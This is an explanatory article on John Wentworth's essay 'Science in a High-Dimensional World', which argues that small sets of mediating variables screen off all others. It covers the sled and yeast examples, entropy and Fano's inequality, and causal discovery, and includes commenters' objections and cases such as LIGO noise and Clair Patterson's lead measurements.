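# Science in a High-Dimensional World: John Wentworth on finding the variables that mediate all others

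## What the post argues

John Wentworth's *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021) is a short essay on how scientists get results that hold up, even though almost anything might affect an experiment and nobody can check everything. Our world is "high-dimensional" in the sense that it takes a huge number of variables to describe. Wentworth argues that a small set of variables usually mediates the influence of all the rest, and that most of the work of research is finding that set.

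Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Daniel Filan interviewed him in the AXRP podcast episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) and introduced him as "an independent AI alignment researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction". Wentworth sets his own research agenda and, by his own account in *How to get into Independent Research on Alignment Agency*, publishes most of his work on the online forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

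The essay appeared on LessWrong on 8 January 2021. It reports no new experiments, and its main examples are imaginary. A moderator of the site later curated it, which means selecting it for a wider readership, and asked for more cases in which the method had worked. In LessWrong's annual review, users vote on posts from an earlier year. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), 238 people voted, and the essay came 12th among the 149 posts with at least one written review. It earned Wentworth a $400 bronze award, according to *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023). One reviewer found the core idea so obviously true that they felt they must have met it before, but could not remember doing so.

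### The sled

Wentworth asks the reader to imagine early scientists who know no mechanics and want to find out what determines how fast a sled goes down a slope. A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as the angle of the slope. The outcome is the variable the scientists are trying to predict or explain, here the sled's speed.

As far as these scientists know, billions of variables could matter, including the angle of the hill, the weight, shape and material of the sled, the weather, the phase of the moon, the altitude, and any blessing or curse on the hill. They also cannot rule out that some deep mathematical law ties the sled to the motions of the planets, butterflies on the far side of the ocean, or the vibrations from foxes' feet in the woods.

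So they keep as much as they can the same. They use a standard sled with standard weights on a flat, smooth piece of wood, treated in a standard way and set at a standard angle. After some experimenting, they find that about a dozen variables need careful control. These are their control variables, which an experimenter holds fixed or takes into account when predicting the outcome. With the dozen fixed, the sled reaches the same speed on every run, to within reasonable precision.

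The speed the scientists measured on a treated plank will presumably not carry over to a real hill, where people actually sled. Wentworth is more interested in what the experiment shows about which variables can be ignored. The planets and foxes kept moving during the trials, but the sled's speed stayed the same, so he infers that their movements don't matter to the speed once the dozen variables are controlled. The scientists have narrowed their list of candidates from billions to about twelve.

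Wentworth hopes that the same list of variables will work for other sleds on other hills. The list does not give a formula for speed, so the scientists would still have to experiment to learn how fast a heavier sled goes on a steeper slope, but they would already know which variables to set and measure.

### Screening off

The planets are irrelevant to the sled only *after controlling for* the dozen variables, and this condition has an exact form in probability theory. Let Y be the outcome, C the control variables and Z any other variable. Then C screens off Z from Y when

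P(Y | C, Z) = P(Y | C)

The left side is the probability of each value of Y for someone who knows both C and Z. The right side is the probability for someone who knows only C. If the two are always equal, someone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from Z, though someone who doesn't know C may still learn a lot.

Take the foxes, and suppose that they do affect the sled after all, because their footsteps pack down the snow on the slope. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In this case it is a chain:

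foxes' footsteps (Z) → surface of the slope (C) → speed of the sled (Y)

The surface is a mediator, meaning a variable, or set of variables, through which the influence of others on the outcome passes.

Suppose, to illustrate the screening with made-up numbers, that the slope is hard-packed on 80% of the mornings after foxes have crossed it and on 30% of other mornings. The sled has a fast run, meaning it beats some chosen speed, 90% of the time on a packed slope and 20% of the time on a loose one. Someone who knows only that foxes crossed the slope should give a fast run a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If no foxes crossed, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. News about foxes therefore helps predict a fast run for someone who hasn't seen the slope. Someone who can see that the snow is packed will put the chance of a fast run at 90% whether or not foxes crossed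 it.

The general reason is short. When the chain contains all the arrows there are, the joint probability of the three variables splits into one factor per step:

P(Z, C, Y) = P(Z) × P(C | Z) × P(Y | C)

The first two factors on the right multiply to P(Z, C). Dividing both sides by P(Z, C) leaves P(Y | C, Z) = P(Y | C), which is the definition of screening off.

If a fox sometimes darts out in front of the sled and makes the rider brake, the diagram also needs an arrow directly from the foxes to the speed. The surface alone then no longer screens off the foxes, since two equally packed slopes can give different speeds depending on whether a fox is nearby. The scientists would have to add another variable, such as whether the rider brakes, so that the two together screen off the foxes again. This is why Wentworth describes the goal as finding *sets* of variables that mediate.

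The essay mostly treats screening off, which concerns what someone can predict, as the same thing as mediation, which concerns what causes what. The two go together in a simple chain, but strictly they are different. The mediators only have to stand between the outcome and whatever acts on it, so they need not screen off the outcome's own effects. For example, if knowing the surface leaves the sled's speed partly uncertain, the distance it coasts at the bottom will still reveal something about how fast it was going.

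### Everything is connected to everything else

A biologist might object that living things do not work like sleds. Knocking out a gene, adding a drug or changing an animal's diet will shift the levels of most of the tens of thousands of proteins, metabolites and signalling molecules in its body, if only slightly. If every change affects everything, looking for a short list of variables that mediate the rest may seem hopeless.

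Wentworth accepts the observation but denies that it rules out a short list. A scientist only needs to find a set of variables that, once controlled, leaves all the others with no influence on the outcome. Suppose that the sled, the slope's material and the slope's angle determine the speed. Billions of other things may also affect the speed, but only through their effects on those three.

Wentworth writes that every protein also interacts with every other through the network as a whole, but the vast majority do not interact directly. The graph is connected but extremely sparse. For example, if there were 20,000 proteins and each directly affected only five others, a change in one would reach five after one step, 25 after two and 125 after three. If the branches seldom overlapped, it could reach the whole network in seven or eight steps. An experimenter who disturbed any one protein might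 then see nearly all of them change, even though each has, on average, only five direct causes. For any one outcome, the question is which variables are its neighbours in the graph.

### Two biologists and their yeast

Wentworth uses two imaginary biologists to show what this means for day-to-day research. One follows the scientific method as schools teach it. This biologist hypothesizes that a compound, "hydroxyhypotheticol", will make yeast cells live longer, so that the population grows faster. The biologist prepares one batch of cultures with the compound and a control batch without it, measures the increase in cell density after 24 hours, and calculates a p-value for the difference.

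The other biologist is annoyed that some cultures of genetically identical yeast flourish while others grow slowly or die out, although the preparation seemed the same each time. The biologist measures and controls everything that comes to mind: the position of the dishes in the incubator, the order of preparation, mutations, viruses that might infect the cultures, signalling chemicals, the age of the initial cell, and combinations of these. Eventually the biologist finds that most of the randomness disappears when every culture starts from cells of the same replicative age, meaning they have divided the same number of times.

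Both biologists form and test hypotheses, but they treat unexplained variation differently. The biologist with the compound sees variation between cultures as noise that makes the effect harder to see. The other tries to explain why the cultures vary, which yields a control variable that every later experiment on those cultures can use. Wentworth argues that effective science in a high-dimensional world looks like this search for the source of the randomness, though he does not want to abolish the first kind of study.

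### Gears

Wentworth calls the resulting picture "gears-level science". The term "gears-level" comes from Valentine, another LessWrong author, who cautioned that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness" (quoted in LessWrong's entry *gears level*). Wentworth had given his own account of the term in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019).

Wentworth describes a closed box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. The organisers of a competition collect hundreds of thousands of data points on how the two rotate, and hundreds of teams submit algorithms to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's. Several of the top teams then combine their algorithms into one elaborate statistical model, which predicts the wheel's rotation very accurately. But nobody can tell from the model what is in the box, because three gears or five might produce exactly the same behaviour. A gears-level model also makes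 predictions about the inside of the system, so someone who opens the box can prove it wrong even if it has predicted every turn of the wheel.

Knowing how a system works inside is useful when conditions change. Someone may attach a motor and turn the crank faster than any human could, or throw a switch that disconnects the gears. Wentworth's real-world example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in almost a century of economic data in which high inflation went with low unemployment. Someone who treats the economy as a black box might conclude from the curve that a government can keep unemployment permanently low by printing money. Central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it and changed their behaviour, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted this, each using a simple model whose "gears" were individual people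 and their expectations.

Screening off links the gearbox example to the sled example. Suppose the data show that, given how the crank is turning now, the wheel's rotation does not depend on how the crank turned earlier. The crank's present rotation then screens off its past rotation. A scientist can infer, without opening the box, that it probably contains no flywheel or other part that retains the effects of earlier turning, or only one too small to matter. Because a list of mediators shows which variables screen off which others, it gives a scientist information about how the system works inside that an accurate prediction alone does not.

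### Four claims

The essay runs together several claims that need different kinds of support. It helps to number them.

1. If a few variables predict an outcome well, then every other variable in the universe is irrelevant to that outcome, given those few. Wentworth argues for this from information theory: a perfectly predictable outcome leaves nothing for a further variable to tell. He grants that a variable may escape notice because it happened to stay constant through all the experiments.

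2. Such small sets usually exist. Wentworth calls this, "in some sense", the central empirical finding of all of science, and says that it holds across many fields and at many scales.

3. Finding these sets is worth more in the long run than one-off tests of single hypotheses. Here he appeals to his own experience and to the many papers he has read. He also gives a reason. The search takes a lot of work, but anyone who reuses the finished model has to measure or control only the variables on the list. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, another of his posts, makes a similar point with a maze. Someone who tries one path after another learns about those paths only. Someone who spots a long chain of walls with a single opening has learned something about the maze itself, which will help with any route from one side of the chain to the other.

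4. Small sets exist because interactions are local and because distant influences can be summarised. Things interact directly only with what is near them, and only so much can be near at once. As for influences from far away, a few numbers usually capture them: the pull of one star on another across a galaxy depends mostly on its total mass and hardly at all on the plasma churning inside. Wentworth later built his theory of natural abstractions on this idea of summaries, and in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update, natural abstraction was still the main focus of his work.

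A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. If every outcome had a million direct causes, it could still be true that good prediction from a few variables rules out the rest, but nobody could ever use that fact. Small sets of mediating variables might be common for reasons unrelated to locality. And someone who agrees that they are common may still prefer the one-off test if the set is hard to find and they only want to know whether a particular compound works.

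## How good prediction rules out other variables, and when it does not

Wentworth needs mutual information for claim 1, though one reviewer of *Science in a High-Dimensional World* wasn't sure why he discussed it. Scientists can't check billions of variables one at a time, so Wentworth needs an argument that rules them all out at once, including those nobody has thought of. Information theory provides a valid one, but it applies only to the conditions in which the scientists made their predictions. It also concerns what someone could learn about the outcome, which may differ from what would change it.

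### The uncertainty that is left

Entropy is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain a variable is. If Y takes the value y with probability P(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero because anyone can predict it perfectly. If the scientists sort the sled's speeds into ten bins, and each bin comes up equally often across all the sleds and slopes they try, the entropy of the bin is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

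The conditional entropy H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows the control variables C. Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that someone removes by learning another. For someone who already knows C, learning a further variable Z removes

I(Y; Z | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Z)

This is zero exactly when C screens off Z from Y. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after learning both C and Z. It can't be negative, so

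I(Y; Z | C) ≤ H(Y | C)

A new variable can't remove more uncertainty than there is.

Z does not appear on the right-hand side, so it can stand for the phase of the moon or for every other variable in the universe taken together. The scientists don't have to list or measure any of them. A group of variables carries at least as much information as any of its members, so a limit on the whole group also applies to each member. The limit also covers variables that are uninformative individually but informative together, such as two coin flips when the outcome is whether they match.

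If the angle and the other controls predict the sled's speed perfectly, a further variable adds no information about the speed for someone who already knows them. The speed is still strongly correlated with the angle across different slopes, so the post's statement that a perfectly predictable variable has zero correlation with everything else is a little loose.

### When the prediction is only nearly perfect

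Wentworth argues that the inference still works when predictions are imperfect, as real ones usually are. If the scientists can predict the speed to within 1%, other variables can influence only that 1%. If their predictions are right 99% of the time, other variables can matter only 1% of the time.

Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, puts a number on this. Let e be the probability that a guess based on the controls is wrong, and n the number of possible outcomes. Then

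H(Y | C) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(n − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability e. To see why, imagine a helper who knows the true bin and has to correct someone else's guess. The helper first reports whether the guess is wrong, which settles h(e) bits of uncertainty. Only if it is wrong does the helper also have to report which of the other n − 1 bins is right.

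With ten bins and a guess that is right 99% of the time, h(0.01) is about 0.08 bits and the other term is 0.01 × log₂ 9, or about 0.03. All other variables together can therefore add at most about 0.11 of the original 3.32 bits.

That figure is an average, and a small average can hide a large effect on a few runs. If a buried stone stops the sled on one run in a hundred, then on that run the stone matters more than all dozen controls. The scientists also have to estimate their success rate from a limited number of trials. With a true error rate of 3%, they would still make 100 correct predictions in a row about one time in 20, and that error rate raises the limit to 0.29 bits. A commenter on the post described several variables that coincide once in a thousand runs. In 100 runs, the scientists would have a 90% chance of never seeing this happen.

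The same commenter objected that billions of variables do affect the sled, by amounts too small to detect. A radar gun that reads to the nearest mile per hour can't distinguish 10.1 from 10.2. In the post, the scientist chooses how finely to define the outcome, which answers most of the objection. If the controls perfectly predict the first two digits of the speed, nothing else is relevant to those two digits, although many other variables may influence the later ones. A variable is therefore irrelevant only at a given level of precision, and a scientist who switches to a more precise instrument has to check again whether other variables matter.

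The scientists in the sled experiment also kept their dozen variables at one set of values, so they learned only that little uncertainty remains at those values. A breeze that makes no measurable difference to a heavy sled may well slow a light one. To support Wentworth's hope that the same list will work for other sleds and hills, the scientists would have to change those values and check that they can still predict the speed.

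### The die

Some outcomes stay uncertain whatever the experimenter controls. A die roll has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, of uncertainty, and there is no practical way to reduce it. Wentworth's solution is to look instead at the distribution of results over a few thousand rolls, which is almost perfectly predictable. In 6,000 rolls of a fair die, the share of sixes will fall between about 15.7% and 17.6% about 95% of the time. He concludes that, to within a small margin, nothing else in the universe is relevant to the overall distribution, though he grants that he still doesn't know what influences any one roll.

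The ignorance he grants could be very large. A machine that rolled one through six in order, repeatedly, would produce a stable distribution, but anyone who had seen the last result could predict the next with certainty. When a person throws the die, the speed and spin of the hand might determine every roll, and the distribution will still stay the same as long as the throws vary in much the same way from day to day. A stable distribution is therefore no reason to think that individual rolls lack hidden causes.

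Another commenter asked where the science was in this, and suggested that the distribution carries information about the causes that all the rolls share. For a die, those would include its shape and balance. That information is useful to a casino, which only needs to know how thousands of rolls will come out. It would not have been enough for Wentworth's second yeast biologist. If the biologist had settled for the distribution, they might have found that a steady share of cultures failed, but never discovered that the age of the initial cells explained most of the failures.

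### Variables that never varied

All these quantities depend on how often things happened *in the experiments*. Wentworth illustrates the danger with air pressure. If nobody thinks to test the sled in a vacuum or a high-pressure chamber, the pressure will be roughly the same on every run. The scientists will predict the speed very well and may conclude that pressure is irrelevant. Pressure is then an accidental control, a variable that matters but stayed constant in every experiment, so nobody saw its influence.

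Calculating mutual information doesn't reveal this mistake. Mutual information is symmetrical, so Y and Z can't share more bits than Z has. A variable that never changes has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the speed is also zero, whether it is irrelevant or decisive. The trials were evidence about foxes because the foxes moved during them. A variable can also change too little for its effect to be noticed. One commenter remarked that a grain of sand on the hill may have no detectable effect on the sled, but a truckload very likely will.

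Another commenter gave an extreme example. Suppose that ice cream melts twice as fast in galaxies without a supermassive black hole at the centre. An experimenter controls the type of ice cream, its initial temperature, the surrounding temperature, the airflow and the humidity, and predicts the melting accurately. The experimenter then announces that this list of relevant variables is complete, but it omits the black hole. No experiment on Earth could reveal the error. The inequality still holds, but the conclusion applies only to ice cream in galaxies like ours.

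Even scientists who vary every variable can miss an effect that depends on a combination they never test. Suppose a certain wax turns sticky only on wet snow, but the scientists test it only on cold, dry mornings and use bare runners on wet days. They would not see the wax or the wet snow slow the sled, and would miss that the two together do. A commenter who described this kind of case noted that a pedant could count the combination as one more variable that stayed constant. In practice, there can be too many combinations to test. A hundred yes-or-no variables form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and have about 10³⁰ possible settings in all. Scientists who skip most of these are assuming that few things interact directly. That assumption is part of claim 4 and doesn't follow from good prediction.

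Wentworth relies on replication to catch variables that the original team held constant by accident, since someone who repeats the experiment in another place will, with luck, vary them. For example, he recalls being surprised when he double-checked the pH of deionized water in Los Angeles. Some things, such as air pressure, may stay the same across every replication, but he argues that they will then probably stay the same outside the lab too. If no lab tests a sled at an unusual pressure, that's probably because people almost never use sleds at one. The results will generally work until someone first predicts a sled's speed in space, and that person will learn something new.

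This is a good reason to use the results, but it means no longer claiming to have ruled out the rest of the universe. It also assumes that laboratories differ from one another about as much as the places where people apply their findings. Laboratories often buy from the same suppliers and work at the same room temperature, so a variable can be constant in all of them but change where the result is applied. People can also change the variable by acting on the result. For example, the Phillips curve broke down after central banks relied on it, because their policy changed the expectations it depended on.

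### Two detectors and some ravens

Some replications are much better than others at exposing an accidental control. The LessWrong author Kotlopou discusses this in *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra*, a February 2026 essay that links to Wentworth's. Any test of a theory also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the instruments work and the samples are clean. A replication that relies on the same assumptions can repeat the same mistake, so Kotlopou recommends comparing methods that share as few assumptions as possible.

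One of the essay's examples is about ferroelectric materials, which have a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. A dozen papers had used the same kind of measurement to argue that certain materials were ferroelectric. A sceptic then tried the measurement on a banana, which is not ferroelectric, and got the same result. Other laboratories could have replicated those papers for years without noticing anything wrong.

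Kotlopou also discusses LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, which are ripples that stretch and squeeze space. Its two detectors, at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, are about 3,000 kilometres apart. Each uses a laser to compare the lengths of its two 4-kilometre arms. *Characterising Transient Noise in the LIGO Detectors* (Nuttall, 2018) reports that the wave LIGO detected in September 2015 changed these lengths by only one part in 10²¹. Storms, traffic or a faulty component can easily cause a change that large.

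A real wave reaches the two sites within 10 milliseconds of each other. Local noise at one site is unrelated to local noise at the other, but two bursts will sometimes coincide by chance. *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) explains how the researchers estimated how often this happens. They shifted one detector's data by far more than 10 milliseconds, so that any remaining coincidences had to be accidental, and repeated this with many different shifts. For the 2015 signal, they calculated a false-alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years.

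The researchers could do this without knowing where the noise came from. Both detectors record "blip transients", short bursts of noise that the researchers had not traced to any of the more than 200,000 channels of data each site collects about its instruments and surroundings. The time shifts still account for these bursts, much as Wentworth's Z accounts for variables that nobody has listed.

But the method fails for any disturbance that strikes both detectors at once, because the shift separates those bursts too. Lightning could cause such a disturbance, since it excites magnetic resonances around the whole planet, so the distance between the detectors does not guarantee that their noise is independent. Abbott and colleagues therefore report a different test, in which researchers generated magnetic fields at the detectors and measured the response. The natural resonances were far too weak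 to produce a strong signal. *Schumann resonance transients and the search for gravitational waves* (2017) likewise describes the rarer, stronger resonances as highly unlikely to imitate a real wave, though worth further study.

People were another possible shared cause. LIGO had a system for injecting fake signals to test whether the researchers would spot them, and *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra* recounts that the researchers spent a few days making sure nobody had set it off. A later detection, of two merging neutron stars, had much more independent support because ordinary telescopes also observed the merger. Telescopes collect light, so they share very few assumptions with LIGO, which compares the lengths of two arms.

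The ravens turned up in the summer of 2017, after the first detection. Nuttall describes bursts of noise at around 90 hertz in the Hanford data, which a search algorithm matched with sounds picked up by a microphone at the end of one arm. The recordings pointed to ravens that staff had seen outside. Researchers found peck marks the size of a raven's beak on the frosted pipes that vent nitrogen there, and when they chipped at the ice, they produced matching noise. The pecking shook the vacuum enclosure, which scattered some of the laser light. Probably nobody had thought to list ravens as a variable, but a raven pecking at the detector in Washington has no effect on the one in Louisiana.

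### Predicting and causing

The microphone at Hanford helped predict the noise, but unplugging it would not have changed the noise. A perfectly accurate speedometer on the sled is a clearer example. Someone who reads it has no uncertainty left about the speed, so by the inequality, the slope, the snow and the weight of the sled add no information. The reading screens off all other variables without mediating their effects on the speed, since moving the needle by hand won't make the sled go faster, while making the slope steeper will.

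Wentworth conceded in the comments that in a few places in the post he should have distinguished variables that are enough to predict the outcome from variables that are enough to cause it when someone intervenes. He left the point out because explaining it would have distracted from the main argument.

His sled experiment partly escapes the problem, because the scientists set their controls before each run, and a variable set in advance can't be an effect of the speed. But good prediction can still hide a cause. For example, a rider might brake harder on steeper slopes and always come down at the same speed. Anyone could then predict the speed without knowing the angle. Because the speed never varies, its entropy is zero and no variable carries information about it. Yet the angle and the brakes both strongly affect the speed, and their effects happen to cancel. *An Introduction to Causal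 Discovery* (2024) notes that methods for inferring causal graphs from data typically assume that effects don't cancel exactly in this way.

Perfect predictability causes trouble for those methods in another way. Take an indoor slope with a perfect thermostat:

thermostat setting → temperature of the slope → speed of the sled

Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the speed from the setting. But the setting fixes the temperature exactly, so someone who knows the setting also learns nothing more from the temperature, which means the remote cause screens off the direct one. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows how the PC algorithm gets a chain of this form wrong. The algorithm, a standard method, removes the link between two variables whenever some other variable screens one off from the other. Here it removes the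 speed's links to both the temperature and the setting, which leaves the speed with no causes.

In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show that the difficulty is general. Their example is a list of numbers, the average of the list, and a third variable that depends on the average plus some random noise. Once either the list or the average is known, the other adds no information about the third variable. They prove that no causal graph can represent exactly this pattern, and they propose a different kind of model that can. The problem matters for Wentworth because many variables that scientists control are summaries like this. The temperature of a gas, for example, depends entirely on the energies of its particles. To find out whether the thermostat setting or the temperature acts directly on the sled, someone has to change one without changing the other, such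 as by heating the slope with a lamp.

### The Markov blanket

The term "screening off" comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who used it in *The Direction of Time* (1956) to analyse common causes. In one of his examples, a group of actors all fall ill with symptoms of food poisoning. Learning that one actor is ill makes it more likely that another is, but may add nothing for someone who already knows that they shared a bad meal. The meal screens off one illness from the other, although it doesn't lie on a causal path from one to the other. A chain and a common cause can therefore produce the same pattern of screening off, and *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* points out that observational data alone can't distinguish causal models that have all the same screening-off relations.

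The computer scientist Judea Pearl extended the idea to whole graphs. Once someone knows a variable's direct causes, only its direct and indirect effects can provide more information about it. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) credits this rule to Pearl's 1988 work. The rule assumes that the graph is correct and includes every important common cause. The direct causes in such a graph are the mediators Wentworth wants, since every other influence on the outcome passes through them.

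Pearl also coined the term "Markov blanket" for a set of variables that screens off an outcome from all other variables, including its effects. In a causal graph, the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects form such a set. A commenter asked Wentworth whether his goal was to find the Markov blanket. The question is reasonable because the post describes the mediators as the outcome's neighbours in the graph, and a variable's neighbours include its direct effects.

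The two sets differ whenever the direct causes leave some uncertainty about the outcome. The blanket then includes the distance the sled coasts along the flat at the bottom, which helps to show how fast it was going. It also includes the stickiness of the snow on the flat, because a sled that stops after 20 metres in sticky snow may have been going faster than one that slides 40 metres over ice. A spectator who arrives late should measure both to estimate the sled's speed, but someone who wants to make the sled reach the bottom faster can ignore them.

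## Finding the variables, and whether they are few

Someone who wants to change an outcome needs to know its direct causes, but researchers start without a causal graph that identifies them. When a commenter compared the search to debugging a computer program, Wentworth agreed that the two problems are very similar and described two steps. The programmer first removes sources of randomness until the bug happens every time, then looks for variables that lie between the program's starting conditions and the bug and are enough by themselves to reproduce it.

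Suppose an online shop sometimes charges the wrong amount. After some trial and error, a programmer finds that this always happens when a certain customer buys certain goods on the last day of the month. Partway through the calculation, the discount comes out negative. The programmer types in a negative discount by hand, for another customer on another day, and the charge is wrong again. The customer, the goods and the date evidently cause the error by making the discount negative.

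Typing in the discount also shows that the discount causes the error and isn't just a sign of it, the way the speedometer's reading is a sign of the sled's speed. The procedure can still go wrong. Another commenter pointed out that programmers' tests often contain bugs, just as an experimenter may have a faulty way of measuring the slope's angle.

### Clair Patterson's lead

One commenter gave a real example from the radio show Radiolab. The geochemist Clair Patterson had to measure tiny amounts of lead in a meteorite to work out the age of the Earth. His readings were far too high. He found lead in his glass vials and ordered new ones made without it, but the readings were still off. The water came through lead pipes, so he distilled it three times. He then found lead in the paint on the walls, the solder in his desk, the dust on the floor, a colleague's lipstick, and his own hair and skin.

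By the end, people stripped to their underwear before entering the lab and put on suits washed in acid. Vents kept air blowing outwards so that dust could not drift in. After years of this, Patterson got his blanks, samples that should contain no lead, down to 0.1 micrograms. In 1956 he published an age of 4.55 billion years, which is still close to the accepted figure.

Any lead in a blank had to come from the laboratory, so Patterson could tell after each change whether some source remained, even if he had no idea what it was. He found many sources and would probably never have finished listing them. But they all spoiled the measurement in the same way, by getting lead into the sample. The suits and the air flow also blocked sources he hadn't thought of. The lead that reached the sample mediated the influence of everything else in the room on the measurement. Patterson had the advantage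 of knowing this mediator from the start, whereas Wentworth's yeast biologist had to discover that the age of the cells mattered.

### Why blind search fails

Patterson's guesses were educated. When a commenter asked how far the post addressed the danger of wasting time on implausible hypotheses, Wentworth replied that it was "completely ignoring those points" but that nobody should ignore them. He explains in an earlier post on optimisation with many variables why random guessing is inadequate.

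The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in a random direction. If the food gets more plentiful it keeps going, and otherwise it tries another direction. This works well in a puddle, which has only three dimensions. Wentworth then imagines a plane in n dimensions that slopes in one direction and is flat in all the others. If someone takes one step in each direction, only one of the n steps leads downhill, so only about 1/n of the effort is useful. With a thousand dimensions, 99.9% of it is wasted. Similarly, an engineer who changed parts of a bridge at random might try hundreds or thousands of struts before reaching the one that fails under load, while one who can see which strut fails first will just change that strut.

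A commenter noticed that the bacterium does better than this, because it moves in a direction that mixes all the dimensions rather than along one at a time. A diagonal step of length 1 changes each of n variables by 1/√n, since the squares of the n changes add up to 1. The useful share of the effort is therefore about 1/√n, which for 10,000 variables is 1% instead of 0.01%.

Wentworth replied that the mathematics was right, but that he had cut it from a draft because distance seldom means anything in real problems with many variables. A bacterium's energy use is roughly proportional to how far it swims, so a short diagonal step takes little energy, but the engineer has to build or simulate a whole new bridge however small the change. Beam width and steel grade also have no common unit, so a step that is tiny for one may be enormous for the other. His intuition was that 1/n is the default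 when a problem has no special structure to exploit. The correction would not make blind search practical, since with a million variables even 1/√n is only 0.1%.

Some outcomes are harder to trace because no single variable predicts them. Suppose yeast cultures thrive only when the preparation room and the incubator are both warm or both cool, because a change of temperature harms the cells. Each is warm half the time, independently of the other. A biologist who sorts past cultures by room temperature or by incubator temperature will see no difference, since half of the cultures thrive either way. The biologist has to look at pairs of variables, and 30 candidate variables form 435 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 22 of those pairs would seem to matter by chance.

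Making the result repeatable first makes the variables much easier to find. If the incubator always stays warm, moving the preparation to a cool room ruins the culture every time, so the biologist easily notices the effect. But the biologist is then controlling the incubator's temperature by accident, and may wrongly conclude that yeast simply needs a warm room.

### Which step is hard

The list of variables doesn't give a formula for the sled's speed, and a commenter who works in fundamental physics argued that finding the list isn't always the hardest step. Wentworth called the search hard "in a big-O sense", a computer science term for how the work a task requires grows with its size. When there are billions of candidate variables, the search takes far more work than everything after it.

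His example was the law of mass action, which relates the rate of a chemical reaction to the concentrations of the substances involved. Before chemists had the law, too many things might have affected the rate for anyone to test them all. Wentworth argued that once chemists know that only temperature and concentrations matter, they can measure the rate at many combinations of these and make a giant table. Finding the law then takes some insight, but mostly guessing and checking.

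The physicist accepted this for much of engineering, medicine and biology, where the last step may be as simple as fitting a curve to the data. But in quantum gravity, physicists know roughly which variables the theory should involve and which data it should explain, and after more than fifty years they still don't have the theory. One could answer for Wentworth that the variables are less settled than this suggests, because the rival approaches disagree about what the basic ones are.

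Wentworth's own argument is weaker for the sled than for chemical reactions, though, because the number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of variables. A table with ten settings for each of three variables needs 1,000 measurements, but a table for a dozen variables needs a trillion. At a million measurements a day, the sled scientists would need about 2,700 years to fill it. To finish sooner, they need a law with a simple form, or at least some knowledge of which variables act separately.

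### Hunting for variation or testing a hypothesis

Wentworth's own yeast example poses a problem for his claim that hunting for sources of variation is worth more in the long run than one-off tests (claim 3). Suppose, as one commenter did, that growth depends on the age of the initial cells multiplied by (1 + the amount of hydroxyhypotheticol). No culture has ever received the compound, so it explains none of the variation between them. A biologist who hunts for sources of variation will therefore find the age of the cells but never the compound, which another biologist would find in a day by adding it to half of the cultures.

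A reviewer of *Science in a High-Dimensional World* gave medicine as a counterexample. Most medical research tries to find out whether a single molecule or treatment helps with a single condition. The condition may depend on many biological, environmental and behavioural factors, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug doesn't need to know them all. A randomised trial handles billions of variables by assigning patients at random, which balances all the variables between the two groups, on average, without anyone having to identify them. But the trial only gives an average effect for patients like those who took part, and doesn't show why some got better and others didn't.

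Wentworth makes his best defence in a comment under the optimisation post. He argues that most treatments don't work, so researchers need a lot of evidence just to pick one that deserves a trial, and the trial adds only the last few bits. His claim holds for a trial that detects a working drug 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 16, which is four bits of evidence. That would raise the drug's chance of working from one in a thousand to less than 2%, or from 50% to 94%.

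Finding these variables also lets later tests use fewer samples. If cell age accounts for 90% of the variance between cultures, a biologist who controls it can test the next compound with about a tenth as many cultures. This is a good reason to search for the variables first when many tests will follow, but it doesn't show that the search is worth more than the tests. Someone with one promising drug and many sick patients should run the trial.

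### Near things and connected things

Commenters also doubted that short lists usually exist (claim 2). One cited 26 models from the journal *Law and Human Behavior*, of which the best explained 40% of the variance in its outcome and the second best only 24%. Another observed that machine-learning models often predict well by using many inputs, but allowed that there might be a simpler structure no one has found yet.

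Wentworth expects short lists because interactions are local (claim 4). A commenter wondered whether this is backwards, and people call things "near" because they influence each other. A child, for example, might learn which points on the retina are neighbours by noticing that their colours tend to match. The commenter recognised that Wentworth's claim would still be informative about the world on this view, because it would be false in a universe where everything had far more such neighbours.

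Physical distance explains little about which proteins interact inside a cell. A yeast cell is a few thousandths of a millimetre across and holds thousands of kinds of protein, most of which can drift into contact with one another. Direct interactions are rare because most proteins bind only to partners that fit them. The locality of physics therefore doesn't guarantee that a graph of biological interactions is sparse, and biologists have to find out by experiment whether it is.

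### A hundred thousand causes of height

Human genetics at first seems to be strong evidence against claim 2. Geneticists compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to find single-letter differences, or variants, that go with a trait. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) uses height to show that many geneticists were wrong to expect a handful of genes to explain most of the inherited variation in a typical trait. The 697 regions of the genome with clear statistical links to height explained only 16% of its variance. The paper estimates that 62% of all common variants either affect height or sit close to one that does, and that more than 100,000 variants independently affect it. The typical variant goes with a height difference of about 0.14 millimetres.

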